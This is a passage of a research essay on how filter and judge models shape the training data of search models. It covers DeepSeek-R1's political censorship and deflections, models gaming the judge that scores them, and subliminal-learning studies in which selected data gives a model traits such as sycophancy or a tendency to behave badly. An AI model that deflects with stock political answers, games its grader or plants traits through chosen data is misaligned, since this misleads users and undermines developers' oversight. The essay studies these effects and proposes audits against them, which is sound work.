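Lee and colleagues did not use their labels as a reward. Doing so would be difficult because annotators often disagreed on whether an answer was acceptable. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same disagreement that made the question unsuitable also affects the scoring, and GRPO could make this worse. If a judge scores 16 equally good answers and arbitrarily gives one 0.82 and the rest 0.80, the higher-scored answer gets an advantage of +3.87.

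Harmful questions can stay in the training data if the reward favours safe answers. Zhan and colleagues mixed them with ordinary questions and had a judge model score the answers. Unsafe answers lost points, while safe answers gained more the more helpful they were, so explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative scored higher than a bare refusal. The model also gained or lost points for each search query. Training this way reduced harmful answers by about 90% compared with training for correctness alone, with similar accuracy on ordinary questions. The same judge seems to have scored the training and test answers, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that judge accepts.

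Yang and colleagues found a way to protect refusals without any harmful questions in the training set. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied harmful searches, and reduced the reward whenever a query moved towards it. Within 200 steps, this restored search safety to the original models' level without lowering accuracy, and it used only 0.3% more computing. Finding the pattern requires a separate set of harmful requests. This method is probably the easier of the two to add for a developer who has already deleted the harmful questions.

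### Writing new questions instead

The last option is to write suitable questions instead of filtering existing ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) at Meta wanted to train a reasoning model to give long, factual answers. They first had a language model pick fact-seeking questions out of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but it let through many low-quality prompts. They instead gave Llama 4 examples of real user prompts and of fact-seeking questions, and had it generate 7,000 new questions that resembled both.

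DeepSeek-R1 may still do well on DeepResearcher's pool despite this failure, because the task is different. Filtering real chats means finding the good questions among requests for poems, code and advice, and many chats mix a factual question with something else. Nearly every item in TriviaQA is already a factual question, so the task there is to remove the few bad ones.

The Meta team also replaced the stored answer. A program splits each response into separate claims and checks them against web search results. The reward is:

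reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims, and F is the number that the search supports. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weight of the last two parts. Without the second part, the model could avoid errors by stating a single correct fact. The third part discourages true but irrelevant facts, such as those one early version gave when it was asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes and answered with a long account of immigration law.

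After training, the share of unsupported claims was 23.1 points lower on average across six tests, and responses contained 23% more correct facts. These gains come from the questions, the reward and the training together, so they don't show that generated questions are better than filtered ones. The reward may be the more useful part for a filter designer, because it checks claims against current search results, so a filter would no longer need to delete a question about Apple's CEO. The filter would still need to delete a question about which smartphone is best, because the reward can't settle it, and one about poisonous gas, because the reward would still favor a correct answer.

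## How the filter model's content rules reach the trained model

"In which Beijing square did students hold mass protests in 1989?" is a good training question. Its answer, Tiananmen Square, is a fact that won't change and that helps nobody do harm. But whether a search model ever practises on it may depend on what another company taught its own chatbot about Chinese politics. In DeepResearcher's case, the route would be:

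1. DeepSeek trains R1, and the training includes content rules about which subjects to avoid and which positions to take.
2. Zheng and colleagues have R1 label harmful questions without stating any content rules, so R1 falls back on the ones it learned from DeepSeek.
3. A program deletes every question that R1 doesn't label "good".
4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Alibaba model, learns to search by practising on the remaining questions.
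5. Other people download the trained model. They may know that it started as an Alibaba model, but probably not that a DeepSeek model helped choose its questions.

R1 has no role after step 3. It writes none of the text that Qwen trains on, and a program that counts matching words scores Qwen's attempts. R1's rules can therefore reach the trained model only through the choice of questions. Most of the evidence on how one model's traits reach another concerns channels that carry more information than a choice of questions does.

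### How DeepSeek-R1 answers political questions

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 deflects. They drew up 96 sensitive categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any prompt that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the rest only if R1 failed to answer properly. R1 refused 2.7% of the remaining prompts outright and gave the other 97.3% a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been part of the country since ancient times.

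To measure how often R1 deflects, Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category, because the collection contains only deflected prompts. R1 deflected all 30 questions in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 of the 96. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

A test in Chinese produced much lower figures. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. It gave no answer for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11%), the answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although R1's written reasoning did. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. The results probably differ mostly because the two studies counted different things. Naseh and colleagues count a stock answer that mentions Taiwan as a deflection, but the same answer would pass a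 keyword test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also tested DeepSeek's models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, R1 and two later DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", so NIST is hardly neutral, but the academic results support the same conclusion.

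How much a model censors can also depend on the language of the prompt. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, calls R1-0528, an updated R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI has tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but with only 7% in English. R1 doesn't become that much more open in English, at least on the prompts in *R1dacted*, so DeepResearcher's English question pool doesn't guarantee that R1's political rules stayed out of its labels.

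Another model from the same company might behave quite differently. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used in making R1, deflected only 13% of the 10,030 prompts. It is less clear how newer models behave, because NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

### Refusing to answer and labelling a question harmful

These studies measured how R1 answers questions, not how it labels them, and refusing to answer a question is different from labelling it harmful. The results show that R1 has political content rules, but not that it applies them when it filters questions.

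R1 might label a question about Tiananmen Square "harmful" because it predicts that a truthful answer would offend someone. But R1 usually gives a stock answer instead of refusing, which suggests that it treats that answer as acceptable, so it might label the question "good". It could also label "Is Taiwan a country?" as "subjective", which many people would find reasonable, but that would remove the question from the training data just as "harmful" would.

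R1 could also cause a question to be deleted without labeling it. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek's own online service blocked four prompts with an error message and returned a blank for eight. If a developer filters through such a service and keeps only questions marked "good", a blank reply or a stock statement about China in place of a label removes the question, just as a "harmful" label would.

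R1 also leaves out its usual written reasoning when it deflects a question. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. If this also happens during labelling, R1 would judge the most politically sensitive questions without the reasoning that was supposed to improve its labels.

A developer could test this directly by writing 1,000 pairs of factual questions that differ mainly in the country. One pair could be the question about Beijing and "In which Prague square did crowds gather in November 1989?" Having R1 label all 2,000 questions with DeepResearcher's prompt would cost less than $2 at the prices assumed earlier. If R1 deleted many more of the questions about China, its political rules would be the most likely cause.

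A second run could use R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics, as Naseh and colleagues describe. The two models share most of their training, so questions that only the original R1 deleted would be good evidence of DeepSeek's political rules. R1-1776 has its own slant, since Perplexity chose the topics and the answers.

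### What NVIDIA found in its teachers' answers

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a small reasoning model trained partly on text written by other models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. When the developers audited this text, they found that some of the "teacher" models occasionally sided with particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". They removed every example that matched certain keyword patterns, such as "our nation", "our party" and "our values".

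NVIDIA doesn't name the teachers responsible or say how many examples it removed. The three patterns it quotes are also crude. "Our values" appears in many harmless company mission statements, and R1's stock answer about Taiwan, as quoted in *R1dacted*, contains none of the three phrases. The full list of patterns may be longer and catch that answer.

NVIDIA's problem is worse than DeepResearcher's but easier to find. Its teacher models had written political claims into the data, where an auditor could read them, and the new model would have learned to repeat them. When a filter model deletes a question for political reasons, nothing in the remaining training set looks suspicious. Reading all 80,000 questions would not show whether one about Tiananmen Square had been removed, so an auditor also needs the deleted questions.

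### Content rules from other places

Political rules can also come from outside China, and from prompts as well as model training. The Korean filter described earlier excluded politics and religion because the researchers wrote those exclusions into the prompt. Choi and colleagues sorted the 653 questions that passed every stage into 13 categories, from gaming to health, none of which is for politics, history or religion. This is partly because of the source material, since people post photographs of plants and broken appliances more often than photographs of parliaments. But a model could be very bad at answering questions about Korean politics and still score well on this test.

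Rules that several developers share are harder to notice. *R1dacted* distinguishes "global censorship", which R1 shares with other models, from "local censorship", which is found only in R1. It compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B. If American companies all taught their models to avoid a subject that a Brazilian or Indian developer would allow, the study would classify that as global, and prompts on the subject would be left out of its collection. This design works well for finding what is unusual about R1, but it can't show that the other three models' rules are neutral.

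A model's rules can also come from more than one source. In a disclosure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have picked up knowledge from other models this way. It could have picked up habits of refusal in the same way, in which case R1 might delete a question partly because of OpenAI's rules.

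### Whether one model can pass on a trait through data

Filtering may leave topics out of the training data. More surprisingly, the filter model's choice of data could also give the trained model one of the filter model's traits, even when the data is unrelated to that trait.

The idea comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before training. The effect also appeared with code and written reasoning. A model could also pick up harmful tendencies from numbers after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

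The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start out identical, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later found no transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, which named dogs as its favourite 10.1% of the time before training and 5.2% after. Even with a shared starting point, students inherit the trait only "sometimes", according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

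DeepResearcher meets neither condition, because R1 and Qwen2.5-7B have different base models and R1 writes none of the training text. Ordinary subliminal learning is therefore a poor explanation for any effect its filter might have.

Some later experiments come closer to filtering, because the biased model only chooses among texts that another model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge model was given an instruction such as to love cats. It then picked a favourite, the list that this instruction made relatively most likely, and a reject, the list it made relatively least likely. The researchers trained the neutral model on these choices in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used both lists, making the favourite more likely and the reject less likely. The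 other method used only the favourites.

Training only on the favourites closely resembles filtering, since the rejected lists are discarded. It raised the measure of preference for cats by 0.90 compared with a control, while DPO raised it by 5.47. Magistrali and colleagues also found that DPO had the larger effect for lions. The filter-like method was weaker even though the judge kept only one list in five and shared its base model with the student. A question filter normally keeps most of the pool.

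Reinforcement learning can also pass a judge's traits to the model being trained. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or numbers while a judge with a favourite animal scored them. They trained the models with GRPO, as DeepResearcher did. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences moved slightly towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one. In several of these settings, the animal the student named barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. DeepResearcher's filter differs even more from the setup that showed transfer, because R1 never scores an attempt.

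### Selecting from existing data

The best evidence that selection alone can pass on a trait comes from preference datasets, where each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with existing datasets and generated no new text. To make a model respond in Spanish, they first measured how much an instruction to write in Spanish changed a teacher model's probabilities for the two answers:

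score = [log P(chosen, with instruction) − log P(chosen)] − [log P(rejected, with instruction) − log P(rejected)]

None of the highest-scoring pairs contained Spanish, yet a model trained on them responded in Spanish. This happened because most pairs have a tiny accidental correlation with the instruction, positive or negative, and training on thousands of positively correlated pairs adds up their small effects in the same direction. This worked across model families, so a shared base model isn't necessary.

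The traits can also be harmful. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes using the method to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs for either sycophancy or a tendency to behave badly. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the targeted trait than models trained on a random subset, which rules out the possibility that any small subset would have had the same effect.

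These experiments select far more strictly than a question filter. Suppose every item in a dataset has a score for how strongly it pushes a model towards a trait, and the scores follow a bell curve. Keeping the top 3.4%, as in the sycophancy experiment, raises the average score by about 2.2 standard deviations. Deleting the lowest 4.7%, the share of Quora questions that Gemini flagged as harmful, raises it by only 0.10. Deleting the lower half, close to the share that the Korean filter removed, would raise it by 0.80. The last two figures are upper limits, because a model that labels questions for harm doesn't sort them by this score.

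Some selection experiments are less strict. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes cutoffs that range from the top 5% of positively scored pairs to all of them, depending on the size of the dataset. Aden-Ali and colleagues warn that selection may work less well on ordinary examples with a single answer, because these are less varied than preference pairs. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) applies a version of the method to such examples and keeps 150 of 50,000. This version still scores the responses, whereas DeepSeek-R1 sees only the questions.

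| Work | What carries the trait | Do the models need a shared base? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | generated numbers, code or reasoning | yes, or a closely related one | trait passed on |
| Magistrali and colleagues | a judge's choice between number lists | tested only with a shared base | preference shifted, unevenly across animals |
| Kim and Choi | a judge's scores | no transfer detected across families | established in 17 of 48 settings |
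| Aden-Ali and colleagues | selected preference pairs | no | trait passed on |
| Zheng and colleagues | deleted questions | the models have different bases | not measured |

Lecture notes from MIT suggest thinking of these effects as amplifying a model's existing tendencies, not as giving it new information. If this also applies to a question filter, R1's deletions can't teach DeepSeek's position on Taiwan to Qwen. They might strengthen or weaken a tendency left by Alibaba's own training, but with so few deletions the effect would probably be too small to detect.

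In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan, which state a political position openly. With 30 such answers, the model deflected 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. But the models DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples from R1 deflected at most 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts, presumably because few of those examples were political. Since training on that much of R1's writing passed on so little of its political behaviour, removing some questions is unlikely to pass on more.

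### When many developers use the same filter

The loss of a topic matters more if it happens in every training set. Suppose five developers start from the same pool, and each uses a filter that wrongly deletes 20% of the questions about a political subject. If the filters make independent mistakes, all five delete a given question only 0.03% of the time. If the developers all use the same filter, 20% of the questions on the subject are missing from all five sets. Real filters fall between these two cases because their errors are partly correlated.

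Developers seem to rely on a fairly small group of models. R1 labelled questions for DeepResearcher and wrote the reasoning that Sreedhar and colleagues used to train safety classifiers. Its successor, R1-0528, wrote code examples for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Qwen3 models wrote, translated, rephrased or judged much of Nemotron's data. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025. Downloads don't measure how often developers use the models as filters, but a free and capable model is an obvious choice for labelling hundreds of thousands of questions.

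A filter's rules can also affect later datasets and models after the filter is no longer in use, as Llama's page scores did in FineWeb-Edu and then SmolLM2. A new classifier trained on R1's labels would likewise copy R1's criteria for harm, even if R1 were never run again. If its developers measured its quality by agreement with R1, they would count every mistake the two shared as correct. Qiu and colleagues use "censorship leakage" to describe the related danger that developers who build on DeepSeek's freely available weights will pass its hidden rules on to unaware users.

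NVIDIA had a small, non-political example of an old filter failing on new material. It applied quality classifiers from an earlier dataset to web pages that Qwen had translated into English, and the classifiers gave high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations. The developers noticed only after training had begun. For the public version of the dataset, they ran another filter that removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test results. Good pages that the classifiers wrongly rejected would be much harder to notice than advertisements they let through.

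### Why the effect may be small

A filter only deletes questions, so it doesn't add false claims to the training data. The trained model keeps whatever it learned about a deleted topic in its earlier training. DeepResearcher can also look the topic up, using search skills it practised on other topics.

Trivia pools also contain few contested questions. If one in 1,000 questions in DeepResearcher's pool touched on a subject R1 avoids, the 80,000-question training set would have had about 80 of them before filtering, and the 34-step training run would have used about nine. Losing all nine would hardly affect the model, but a developer building a search tool for historians or journalists could lose a large share of the questions on a relevant topic.

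Human labels aren't neutral either, because annotators apply their own rules, which nobody can inspect completely. But each annotator's bias affects only the questions that person labels. If one of 20 annotators deletes every question about Taiwan and each labels an equal share of the pool, about 5% of those questions disappear, whereas a filter model with the same rule deletes them all. The advantage of using a team shrinks if the annotators follow one employer's instructions or live under the same censorship laws.

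### Making the rules visible

Developers can reduce the risk by writing the rules themselves. They could state in the prompt that questions about wars, protests, governments and disputed territories are acceptable if they have a factual answer. R1 might not follow this rule perfectly, but readers could see what the developers intended and test whether the labels match.

Publishing the deletions would help more, because it would show what the filter did. DeepResearcher's questions came from public datasets, so listing the IDs and labels of the deleted questions would be enough. Anyone could then count how many questions about China, abortion or the Second World War were deleted, and calculate the topic loss. A developer with private data could publish counts by topic and withhold the few questions that are dangerous in themselves.

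Comparing the filter with one from another developer can reveal rules that only one of them has. Suppose each filter labels 200 questions harmful and they agree on 120. The developer training the new model could delete those 120 and have a person read the 160 on which the filters differ, which would take just under an hour at 20 seconds each. The comparison would not reveal rules that both filters had been taught, so a person should also read some of the 120 deleted questions. These checks would also give some protection against a filter model deliberately trained to distort other people's data.
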